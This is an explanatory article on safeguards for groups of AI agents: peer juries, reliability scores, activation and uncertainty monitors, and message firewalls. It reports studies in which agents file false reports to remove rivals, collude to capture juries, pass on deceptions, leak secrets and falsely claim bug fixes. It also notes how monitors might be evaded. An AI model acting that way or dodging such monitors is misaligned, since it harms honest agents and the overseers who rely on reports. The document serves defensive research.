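This is a strong result in a favourable setting. Software can check a Lean proof, so an agent that suspects fraud doesn't have to rely on its colleagues' word. A team judging whether a tester vouched for bad code in good faith would have much less evidence. The 200 simulations were also spread across 37 conditions, with only five or six in each, so an injustice that occurs once in fifty runs could easily fail to appear in any one condition.

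### From accusation to verdict

In outline, Google DeepMind's agents reviewed each other's work and juries decided on the sanctions. A simple peer jury could handle a false proof as follows:

1. An agent reads a proof in the shared library, sees that its statement differs from the original conjecture, and files an accusation that names the proof and its author.
2. The system draws five jurors at random from the other members.
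3. Each juror compares the two statements, reruns the proof checker and votes without seeing how the others voted.
4. If at least three jurors find fraud, the system retracts the proof and expels its author. Otherwise the proof stays in the library.

The vote is secret because agents tend to adopt an answer their peers already agree on. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, and the protocol conceals votes for this reason. It also rewards voters in the minority if later evidence proves them right. Secrecy doesn't make the jurors fully independent, though. Five copies of one model may all overlook the same altered statement, and rerunning the checker won't help if the checker misses it too.

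### How a coalition captures a jury

Jurors who ignore the evidence are a greater danger than honest mistakes. In Google DeepMind's simulations, a dishonest coalition of about half the members could take over the peer juries and use them to remove honest agents.

The arithmetic of the five-member jury shows why. Suppose coalition members always vote for their own side and honest jurors always judge correctly. If a share p of the members is dishonest, the probability that a random jury has at least three dishonest jurors is

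10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five dishonest jurors. When 30% of members are dishonest, these chances are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, or about 16% in total. When half are dishonest, the probability of a dishonest majority is 50%, because an honest majority is equally likely.

A 16% risk accumulates if the coalition can accuse the same member repeatedly. After four accusations, each heard by a fresh jury, an honest member has a 51% chance of having been expelled. A group could limit this risk by refusing to hear the same charge twice without new evidence, or by penalizing members whose accusations fail.

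Larger juries help only when most members of the group are honest. If 30% of members are dishonest, the chance of a dishonest majority falls to 8% on a jury of 11 and 3% on a jury of 21. If half are dishonest, the chance is 50% on any jury with an odd number of seats. If the dishonest coalition makes up 60% of the group, it controls 68% of five-member juries and a higher share of larger odd-sized ones.

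Requiring more votes for a conviction protects honest members, but it also protects the coalition's members when they are guilty:

| Votes needed to expel | Dishonest members | Accused honest member expelled | Guilty coalition member acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 30% | 3% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 30% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 of 5 | 50% | 19% | 81% |
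| 5 of 5 | 50% | 3% | 97% |

A group can set different vote thresholds for different actions. It could retract a proof on three votes, since it can restore the proof later, and require four or five votes to expel the author.

Expulsions also change who can serve on later juries. If a dishonest coalition makes up 30% of the group and both sides file equally many accusations, juries expel an accused coalition member 84% of the time and an accused honest member 16% of the time. The coalition shrinks, and later juries are more likely to decide correctly. To increase its share of the group, the coalition would have to file about twelve times as many accusations as honest members. Once it has more than half of the group, the process favours it, and each honest member it expels makes the next expulsion easier. This threshold is consistent with the share at which Google DeepMind saw juries fail,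 and classical theory also requires an honest majority for votes on a shared board.

EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than ordinary peer juries. A likely reason is that a coalition's share of the membership no longer determines its share of the jury seats. However, the group then has to trust whoever appoints the jurors.

### Members who accuse falsely

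A dishonest member who is not on the jury can also do harm by filing false accusations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in three competitive settings. In the first, marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users, under rules against deceptive claims. In the second, pairs of chatbot services answered the same request, and simulated users chose the better answer. In the third, fishing agents shared a lake that they could ruin by overfishing. Groups had between 4 and 64 members and played for 15 rounds. Any agent could report another, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing afterward.

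Half the agents in each group were "bad". Some had instructions to win at all costs, sometimes with encouragement to abuse the reports. Others ran on a version of the model that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad advice and insecure code. That training did not involve reporting, yet in the marketing and chatbot settings these agents filed a much larger share of false reports than good agents did. Some explicitly reasoned that a report would eliminate a competitor.

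In the fishery, the same specially trained agents mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that they did this out of self-interest too, since removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for everyone else, while a marketing agent gains from removing any rival, honest or not.

Under the simplest rule, a single report was enough to remove an agent. With the specially trained agents, good members of the marketing and chatbot groups were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the group was removed within three rounds.

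Ye and Steinhardt then tried four better rules. In "Checked", a small language model examines the accused agent's recent actions and removes it only if it finds a clear violation. A false accuser loses nothing and can try again in the next round. "Backfire" removes the accuser if the check fails, which punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie. "RepVote" and "EscRepVote" instead keep a reliability score for each agent that files reports. They work as follows:

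1. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3.
2. When an agent reports a peer, the system adds the reporter's score to the peer's suspicion total.
3. When that total reaches 2/3, the small model checks the peer's recent actions. One report from an agent with no history is therefore enough to start a check.
4. If the model finds a clear violation, the system removes the peer. In either case, it updates the scores of everyone who contributed a report and resets the total to zero.

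In RepVote, an agent with v accurate reports and f false ones has a score of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f). One false report lowers the score from 2/3 to 1/2, and two accurate ones restore it. An agent can exploit this by mixing accurate reports with false ones. Even if it sends two false reports for every accurate one, its score never falls below about 1/3.

EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the last. The score is

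(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k is an extra weight on false reports. If k is 3, one false report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. At 1/3, a report counts for only half of what is needed to start a check, and at 1/6 for a quarter. The agent would need six accurate reports to recover from one false one and 18 to recover from two, so a habitual liar gradually loses its influence. It does not lose its place in the group unless others report it for breaking the rules.

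The table gives results for the specially trained agents. Each score measures how well a rule removed bad agents without removing good ones, and removing agents at random would score 1.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
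| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire scored highest in five combinations, all with agents encouraged to abuse the reports, because those agents lied often enough to be removed. But it also had the lowest score of any rule, 0.72, which means that it removed good agents faster than bad ones in that combination. EscRepVote is therefore the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of dishonesty to expect.

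These rules use computation mainly on the text that the checking model has to process. EscRepVote also needed less of this text than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations, because reports from discredited agents seldom started a check. The amount it needed ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's.

EscRepVote did well with half the members dishonest, about the share at which a coalition took control of Google DeepMind's peer juries. The two results are compatible because a separate model decided Ye and Steinhardt's cases, so the bad agents had no votes to combine, and they rarely tried to coordinate. A determined coalition could have its members take turns making false reports, since each member's first one still counts in full. An outsider that can create new names could get a fresh score of 2/3 with each one. *Deliberative Curation* limits newcomers' influence until they move up through a system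 of tiers.

The study has other gaps. It sorts agents into good and bad, while real agents may break a rule once under pressure. It used another language model to determine which agents had actually broken the rules, and a more expensive judge agreed with that model on 81% to 89% of agents. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a sophisticated adversary could try to deceive the checking model directly, which their agents did not do.

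### Penalties, and revenge on those who report

Expelling an offender stops it directly, but a milder sanction works only if the offender responds to it. *Guardrails Between Agents* tested milder sanctions in a simulated town of ten agents. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. A crime such as intimidation earned the offender "Influence", which raised its pay. A victim or witness could report the crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost more Influence than the crime had earned.

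The study compared two standards of proof. In the first condition, the simulation decided at random whether a report succeeded, with a 49% chance for intimidation and 30% for a punch, based on how often police in New South Wales take legal action. In the second, a signed record of every action determined the outcome. In the first condition, 21 of 50 reports (42%) succeeded, compared with 36 of 39 (92%) in the second, where the other three matched no crime. Much of this gap follows from the rates the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how reliable agents are as witnesses.

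The group with the signed record committed fewer crimes in four of five paired runs, and 118 against 154 in total. Among the nine agents other than Anchor, the main offender, crimes fell from 28 to 11. The record may not account for the whole difference, because the instructions in that condition also included the promise that "a reported crime is always proven".

Anchor, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict, hardly changed its behavior. In both conditions, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a penalty.

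The penalties would not have deterred a purely calculating agent either. An agent gained 80 points of Influence from intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, agents would have to report more than 38% of cases if every report was proven, or more than 78% if reports were proven at the police rate.

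Reporting can also make an agent a target. In a version of the town where agents had to walk to a police station to file a report, offenders later committed 28 crimes against agents that had reported them in one condition and 33 in the other. When agents could report from anywhere, the numbers were 15 and 17. *Guardrails Between Agents* calls this retribution. Some of it may be coincidence, because an agent that attacks others constantly will sometimes hit one that has reported it, and the study doesn't show how often the same agents were attacked before they reported anything. Of the 33 crimes, 25 came from a single run. Still, a group that relies on its members' reports has reason to hide the accuser's name from the accused. The system can still use the name to update the accuser's reliability score.

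### When the judge cheats

In the town runs described so far, one honest program judged every report. *Guardrails Between Agents* then removed this neutral judge and divided the ten agents among three organisations. One organisation, which included Anchor, hosted the platform. It blocked attempted crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. While this host was honest, it blocked 69 attempts and no crime took place.

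The researchers then programmed the host to cheat. It stopped blocking its own agents, deleted their crimes from the log, and had them file a false report against an outsider every four simulated hours. Anchor committed 71 crimes over five runs. The host rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed about its side and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of which penalised an innocent agent. Anchor also attacked members of its own organisation, who filed 15 of the rejected complaints.

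A shared record prevented both kinds of harm. Each organisation kept its own copy, and an action took effect only if every organisation other than the author's accepted it. A report succeeded only if organisations other than the accused's could confirm the crime. With the same cheating code running, no crime took place and all 55 false reports failed. This result follows almost directly from the rules, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested only one dishonest organisation, so the result doesn't show what happens when two of the three work together.

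Agents from the two honest organisations kept complaining to a host that never upheld a complaint. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected them to stop complaining or to strike back. The agents attempted about as many attacks on the host's agents as they had when the host was honest, and nobody proposed removing one of those agents. Their persistence may have been reasonable, since their instructions still included the assurance that a reported crime "is proven from the record". But a group may keep relying on a corrupt judge for some time, even when its members have enough votes to act.

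The evidence from the town is narrow. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier Grok model had produced a very violent society in a similar simulation. Each condition had three to five runs of two or three simulated days, and one agent committed most of the crimes. The agents could not attack the record itself. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published all their data, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it.

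### Voting to expel a member

A group can also decide expulsions by a vote of all its members instead of using a judge. The result depends heavily on the ballot's contents. Rehm had five agents manage a shared fishery and write their own laws as short computer programs. Before each vote, the system tested the proposed law on a copy of the fishery and showed the agents its immediate effects. Laws could limit catches, move money or remove a member.

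Agents often proposed removing a member when food ran short, but rarely approved it. Laws whose preview named the member who would be removed made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of them passed. Other laws contained a conditional removal, so their preview showed nobody leaving. These were less common, but 7.1% of them passed.

The two kinds of law may differ in other ways, so Rehm took one real law and varied when it removed members. Agents running on eight models cast 2,400 ballots on this law and its variants. The law passed 8% of the time when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal was delayed until a future crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, although most of them described the removal in their own words and so apparently understood what the law could do.

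In these votes, the fishery could not feed everyone and the member facing removal had done nothing wrong, so a refusal to expel it isn't necessarily a failure. But a group that votes on punishing cheats risks deciding by the form of the proposal more than by its merits. A coalition could win support for a general rule that it had written to catch a particular honest member later. A group might also spare a proven cheat because the ballot names that member.

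Agents wrote removal rules that named nobody, and a preview then showed whom each rule would remove. In seven of the eight models, authors also supported their own rule less often when it would remove them. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when the rule removed a peer and 3% of the time when it removed the author.

Agreeing on the rule before anyone knows whom it will affect reduces this bias, but the 55% approval rate suggests that members may then agree too easily. A fairer procedure would have the group first vote on which conduct deserves expulsion, with examples of whom the rule could catch, and later have jurors with no stake in the case decide only whether the accused had done it. Rehm did not test such a procedure. In a related experiment, agents were less willing to approve a law expelling a named member when a note said that removal requires due process.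 This note deterred them more than one saying that the member would die. Their caution may have been sensible, since the law removed the member without a hearing.

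## Which safeguards added by designers help?

Juries and reliability scores work only if some member notices a problem and reports it. Designers can also add safeguards around the agents, such as a program that monitors for problems, a second route for important evidence, or rules about which messages an agent may act on. These safeguards sometimes block honest work, slow the group down or use extra computation.

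### Watching for a confused agent

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested an early monitor of this kind using a detective game they modelled on *Guess Who*. Their "rogue" agents are mostly confused, not hostile. In one version of the game, an agent called Accuser knows what the culprit looks like but cannot see the suspects. A second agent, Intel, has descriptions of all ten suspects but doesn't know which one is guilty. In the other version, every agent can see all 20 suspects, each agent holds different facts about the culprit, and any agent may make the accusation. An accusation ends the game whether it is right or wrong, so one agent that guesses too early can lose the game for everyone.

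Wherever an agent names a suspect, the monitor examines the probability distribution from which the language model chooses its words. It ignores what the messages mean. One of its measures is entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of option i. An agent that gives one suspect 97% and three others 1% each has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. An agent that gives four suspects 25% each has an entropy of 2 bits, which means it is close to guessing. A classifier trained on earlier games combines such measures with the number of turns played to estimate the chance of success. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system intervenes.

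In the detective game, the intervention restarts the whole game. Barbi and colleagues also used GovSim, a simulated fishery in which agents share a stock of fish. A catch in GovSim cannot be undone, so the intervention erases only the latest discussion and lets the agents hold it again, without telling them.

The table shows how many percentage points the monitor added to the share of detective games won.

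| Model | Accuser and Intel | All agents see the suspects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.3 | 4.5 |

Allowing a second restart raised the average gain in the first version from 9.0 to 11.8 points but added nothing in the second version. In the fishery, groups running on Qwen 1.5 110B kept the fish stock alive in 11 of 20 games, up from 7, though the difference could be chance. GPT-4o groups already survived every game, and their efficiency rose from 69% to 76%.

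A restart gives agents a second try, which might help even at a random moment. To test this, Barbi and colleagues let their worst classifier decide when to restart. Qwen then won 62.0% of games, compared with 59.8% without restarts and 70.1% with the best classifier, so most of the gain came from restarting at the right time. When they redid only the step of the agent that set off the alarm, the rate fell to 56.6%, perhaps because the damage was already in the conversation.

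Games with the monitor took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns. The researchers reviewed 50 alarms and found no clear fault behind 24% of them. In about half, an agent had shared false information. An unnecessary restart does little harm in a game, but in a work task it could erase hours of progress. The method also needs a record of past successes and failures to learn from. It would probably miss an infiltrator, because a liar that has already decided what to say need not be uncertain.

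### From alarms to decisions

Later monitors are designed to find the exact step where a task goes wrong. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "decisive error" as the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the group to succeed. After each step, its monitor reads the conversation so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. The researchers trained the monitor on pairs of transcripts that differed by one turn, with the error present only in the second. The monitor, a small model with 7 billion parameters, scored 19.9% higher than the best commercial model on a measure that requires identifying the exact step, and its guesses were about three times closer to the correct step. Language models had labelled many of the errors, so part of this advantage may come from learning to match their judgments.

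Correctly detecting an error doesn't always justify interrupting the agent. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by single agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of these (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The share was 55% in one set of tasks and 33% in the other, although the two sets also used different models. A monitor that interrupted every error would have interrupted many agents that were about to recover. Waiting is riskier in a group, because other agents may act on the error before the agent that made it corrects it.

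An operator also needs to know how often a monitor errs before relying on it. *Learn then Bet* (2026) uses a finite number of recorded runs to prove upper limits on a monitor's rates of false alarms and missed failures. Such limits generally hold only if future runs resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker has no reason to keep them similar. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that a monitor that is itself an agent has the same weaknesses as the agents it supervises. Fixed rules can give firmer guarantees but cover fewer new kinds of failure.

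### Reading messages or activations

A hijacked agent may still be confident, so some detectors look for unusual relations between members' messages. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes G-Safeguard, which treats the group as a graph with agents as points and messages as links. A neural network trained on labelled attacks combines each agent's messages with those of its neighbours to identify harmful agents, which the system then isolates. BlindGuard, a related detector, is trained without labelled attacks. XG-Guard, from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), examines single words as well as sentences, so it can show an operator which words made an agent look suspicious.

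Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, compared two of these detectors with their own system, AcMAS, which reads activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. AcMAS works as follows:

1. It records the activations at the end of many normal responses, treats each record as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and averages the arrows.
2. When an agent writes a new response, it measures the divergence δ = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the new arrow and the average.
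3. If δ exceeds 0.12, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees, it flags the agent.
4. It moves the flagged agent's activations towards the average and has the agent write the response again. The correction grows with the divergence and is complete at δ = 0.35.

The attacks used disguised instructions, misleading tool results and false memories. The table averages the results over five sets of tasks. In half of the tests, all agents spoke in fixed rounds, and in the other half they worked at irregular times, as agents on a message board do.

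| Detector | Timing | Compromised agents flagged | Normal agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | Fixed rounds | 80% | 23% |
| G-Safeguard | Irregular | 51% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | Fixed rounds | 61% | 33% |
| BlindGuard | Irregular | 39% | 55% |
| AcMAS | Fixed rounds | 94% | 5% |
| AcMAS | Irregular | 93% | 6% |

When agents sent messages at irregular times, G-Safeguard's flags gave almost no information about which agents were compromised, and BlindGuard flagged normal agents more often than compromised ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to graph detectors' assumption that all agents send messages in sync. The graph detectors' scores also varied greatly between runs, and the winning system's developers ran the comparison, so the size of the performance gap is less certain than its direction.

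Because most members are normally honest, even a 5% false-alarm rate leads to many false accusations. In a group of ten with one compromised member, about one in three AcMAS flags would be false, as would nearly three in four G-Safeguard flags in fixed rounds.

How a safeguard responds to a flagged agent also matters. In one set of tasks, five specialised agents each did a different part of the work. When G-Safeguard isolated suspected agents, the share of tasks for which the group produced an answer, right or wrong, fell from 96% to 68%. AcMAS corrects suspected agents instead, and the share was 98%, but it also fell to 68% when the researchers made AcMAS isolate them. A better detector therefore does not avoid the harm of removing an agent whose job no other agent can do. Correction also reduced the attackers' success rate to between 2% and 5%, from 85% or more without a defence.

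Detection added about 0.2% to the models' running time, and each correction added about 12%. The main restriction is that an operator can read activations in an open model on its own computers but usually not in a commercial model it rents. An attacker might also avoid detection by shifting an agent's activations gradually, a problem Xu and colleagues leave for later work.

### An agent about to give in

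Activations can also show that an honest agent is about to give in to another agent on its team. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, gave one agent a secret, such as a password-like token for releasing software, and a rule never to share it. A second agent on the same team channel spent up to 20 rounds asking for the secret. The first agent often refused several times before giving in. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, scored the first agent before each output.

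The probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) by a Qwen model when its threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless outputs. A commercial monitor that read the conversation without special training caught 10 at a similar rate of false flags. A simple text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe ranked the outputs almost as well, so most of the probe's advantage came from the training. An operator without access to activations could therefore get much of the benefit by training a text classifier.

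The probe gives warning only just before a leak. It ranked the leaking output above a harmless one from the same scenario and round 96% of the time, but its predictions of whether an agent would ever leak were right only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. It also responds more to disclosure than to rule-breaking. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged at least 97% of disclosures, including permitted ones.

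Small error rates add up over a long conversation. Agents that never leaked produced a median of 23 scored outputs each. If each output had an independent 5% chance of a false flag, 69% of such conversations (1 − 0.95²³) would contain at least one. The actual share was 59%, because false flags tended to occur together. A system that halted an agent at every flag would therefore stop most agents that were following their rule. When the threshold was raised until only about one harmless conversation in 20 triggered an alarm, the number of leaks caught fell to 10 of 38. Raghav suggests using the lenient threshold to send an output for review and the strict one to halt an agent. The reviewer should have information that the first check lacked, since a second check on the same text caught no additional leaks.

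All of these leaks were exact copies of the secret, so an ordinary text filter would have caught them too. The probe would be most useful against reworded or encoded leaks, which the study did not test.

### How the group is connected

Designers can also limit the damage from a bad agent by choosing who reports to whom, even if they can't identify the bad agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into six existing systems that wrote code, solved mathematics problems, translated or judged texts. Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes work to the next, by 10.5% in flat groups, where agents talk as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchies than 5.5%, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The researchers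 attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a senior agent, such as a judge, that sees several agents' versions of the same work.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, found almost the opposite when they damaged, delayed or removed messages without changing the agents themselves. Flat groups completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

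The disagreement is mostly explained by what each group's final decision-maker could see. In Zhou's hierarchy, the supervisor received evidence from one worker by one route. The flat group was a chain with a second route that carried the same worker's evidence directly to the final agent. This extra route raised success by about 66 percentage points when the message handing over the evidence was lost, but by less than one point when the fault came before the routes divided. It could not have exposed a dishonest worker, because the same false report would have arrived by both routes. Huang's judge was better protected against a bad member because it could compare work by different agents. A designer should therefore count the independent sources that reach the decision-maker, whatever the structure is called.

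*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of how a central checker reduces failures. Suppose n agents each do one part of a job, each errs independently with probability p, and any uncaught error makes the job fail. Without a checker, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a central agent catches a share d of the errors, the probability falls to 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. With five agents that each err 5% of the time, 23% of jobs fail without a checker and 6% fail with one that catches three quarters of the errors. The paper also cites measurements in which errors grew 17.2-fold in groups whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in groups with a central agent. Those figures average over varied tasks, so the formula cannot reproduce them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also found no error correction in groups whose members worked separately,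 while agents that debated could check each other by challenge and response.

Designers can tell existing agents to check messages or add a new agent to do it. Huang and colleagues tested a "Challenger" instruction, which told every agent to question what it received, and an "Inspector" agent, which read and corrected every message. In a three-agent chain that wrote code, a faulty programmer cut the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%. The instruction raised it back to 70.7%, the Inspector to 74.4%, and both together to 75.0%. With no faulty agent, the instruction lowered success slightly, to 74.6%. The Inspector needs extra computation for every message, and a corrupt Inspector could alter all of them. In two other systems, faults in the agent that assigned the work did more harm than faults in the agent that carried it out.

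Missing information is harder to notice than a missing message. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 76.2% of the failures caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of trouble. The researchers added a check that compared each message with a list of the evidence it should contain and fetched the evidence again if something was missing. With the check, the success rate after incomplete messages rose from 55.6% to 100%. The check depended on receiving intact evidence when it fetched again. In a chain, it raised the number of successes from 0 to 18 in 18 runs when only the first delivery was corrupt, but it rescued no runs when the repeat deliveries were corrupt too.

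### When agents serve different owners

These safeguards assume that one designer controls the whole group. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with different owners. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and messages. Current harnesses mainly handle how an agent deals with its owner, and the researchers argue that agents also need one for dealing with strangers. In their tests, agents arranged meetings between a professor and one to seven students or teaching assistants. All the agents ran on GPT-5.4, except that in some tests one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

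Honest agents had trouble arranging meetings even without an attacker. With private messages and a separate memory for each conversation, two GPT-5.4 agents averaged 162 messages to arrange one meeting, largely because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other. Mixed groups never arranged a meeting for three or more assistants, partly because the professor's agent could not combine replies from different conversations. Giving each agent one shared memory raised their success rate with seven assistants from 0% to 90%, but it also led the professor's agent to send students updates about other students' meetings.

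The researchers then tried group messaging in which every agent received all messages in the same order. This reduced the number of messages by a factor of 20 to 25 in the GPT-5.4 groups and 3 to 10 in the mixed ones. Success did not rise consistently, and it tended to fall in the mixed groups. The system ordered messages after agents had written them, so several agents could still reply to an outdated proposal at the same time.

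A faulty agent could exploit the same channels with ordinary messages. One that kept making polite excuses often got the whole meeting postponed, because nobody had said how many people had to attend. In another test, students' agents each asked about a single weekday so that an adversary could piece together the professor's schedule for the week. The professor's agent named the events on its calendar in every run.

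In the deception experiment, an agent falsely told its counterpart that another commitment in the desired time slot had been cancelled. The agents refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on the falsehood when a dishonest owner presented it to them as fact. In one run, Alvarez's agent demanded verification and offered a different time. In another, it deleted the existing commitment and booked the student's meeting. Some agents acted on the claim even after recognising that it was unverified. The deception succeeded in every run when all agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs in the mixed setting. The researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4, so the difference may overstate Claude's resistance.

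To prevent such failures, Chugh and colleagues propose a harness with five layers:

1. Verifiable identities, with signed messages.
2. Reliable group communication, in which the system decides who speaks next before any agent starts writing.
3. A personal firewall that checks each incoming message against the owner's rules and the sender's authority, in a separate context where the message cannot influence the agent.
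4. Shared norms for the task, such as how many people must attend a meeting and who may postpone it.
5. Institutions that keep records which nobody can secretly alter, investigate complaints and impose penalties.

The researchers tested only a simple form of the second layer, the ordered group messaging, and its results were mixed. Deciding the next speaker in advance might prevent agents from talking over each other, but it would make them wait. The firewall would need extra computation for every message. The researchers didn't measure the delay or the extra computation.

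In the deception experiment, a signature would not have stopped the false cancellation, because the agent that sent it was using its own name. A firewall that allowed only a meeting's organiser to cancel it would have blocked the claim without judging whether the sender was lying. An institution could punish the deception later, but the original commitment would already be gone.

### A test report and a phone call

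The value of a warning depends on what the group can do next. Suppose the team repairing the online shop's checkout receives two reports. A tester posts, "All tests pass," and a support agent posts, "The bank told me by phone that it has refunded the double charges." A computer can repeat the tests, but only the support agent heard the call.

A hypothetical detector flags 94% of false reports and 5% of true ones. These rates resemble AcMAS's results for compromised agents, though no experiment has shown that AcMAS can judge individual reports this well. Given 100 reports of each kind, with ten false reports in each set, the detector would flag about 9.4 false reports and 4.5 true ones per set, or about 14 in total. For the test reports, the team reruns the tests behind those 14, rejects the false reports and clears the honest testers. The detector saves about 86 reruns and misses fewer than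 one false report on average. If reruns take little time and compute, the team could rerun the tests for all 100 reports and do without the detector.

The same 14 flags on the phone reports don't show which reports are true. If the team rejects them all, it discards four or five true reports to stop nine false ones. If it asks the support agent to confirm a report, it gets the same testimony. It needs a bank statement, or a call to the bank by another member using a number that the support agent did not supply.

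| Safeguard | "All tests pass" | "The bank has refunded the charges" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty monitor | Can prompt a rerun when the tester is confused | May catch an agent that is unsure what it heard, but not a confident liar |
| Activation detector | Narrows down which tests to rerun | Raises a suspicion that the team must settle by other means |
| Second route from the same agent | Restores a lost or incomplete report | Restores a lost report but also repeats a lie |
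| Inspector | Can run the tests itself | Can judge only whether the story is plausible, unless it gets the bank's record |
| Firewall rule | Can block a release without a test log from a trusted machine | Can keep the complaint open until a statement arrives from the bank |

Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast in coding work. Errors in a program's grammar did little harm to a team that used a compiler, which automatically rejects code containing them. But when a faulty agent left a bug in place and added a comment saying it had fixed it, other agents trusted the comment and approved the code, although a machine could have tested whether the bug was gone.

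The support agent might also be honest but deceived by a fraudster posing as the bank. Because it would be neither confused nor hijacked, its uncertainty and activations could both look normal. The firewall rule would still keep the complaint open because it requires the bank's own record.
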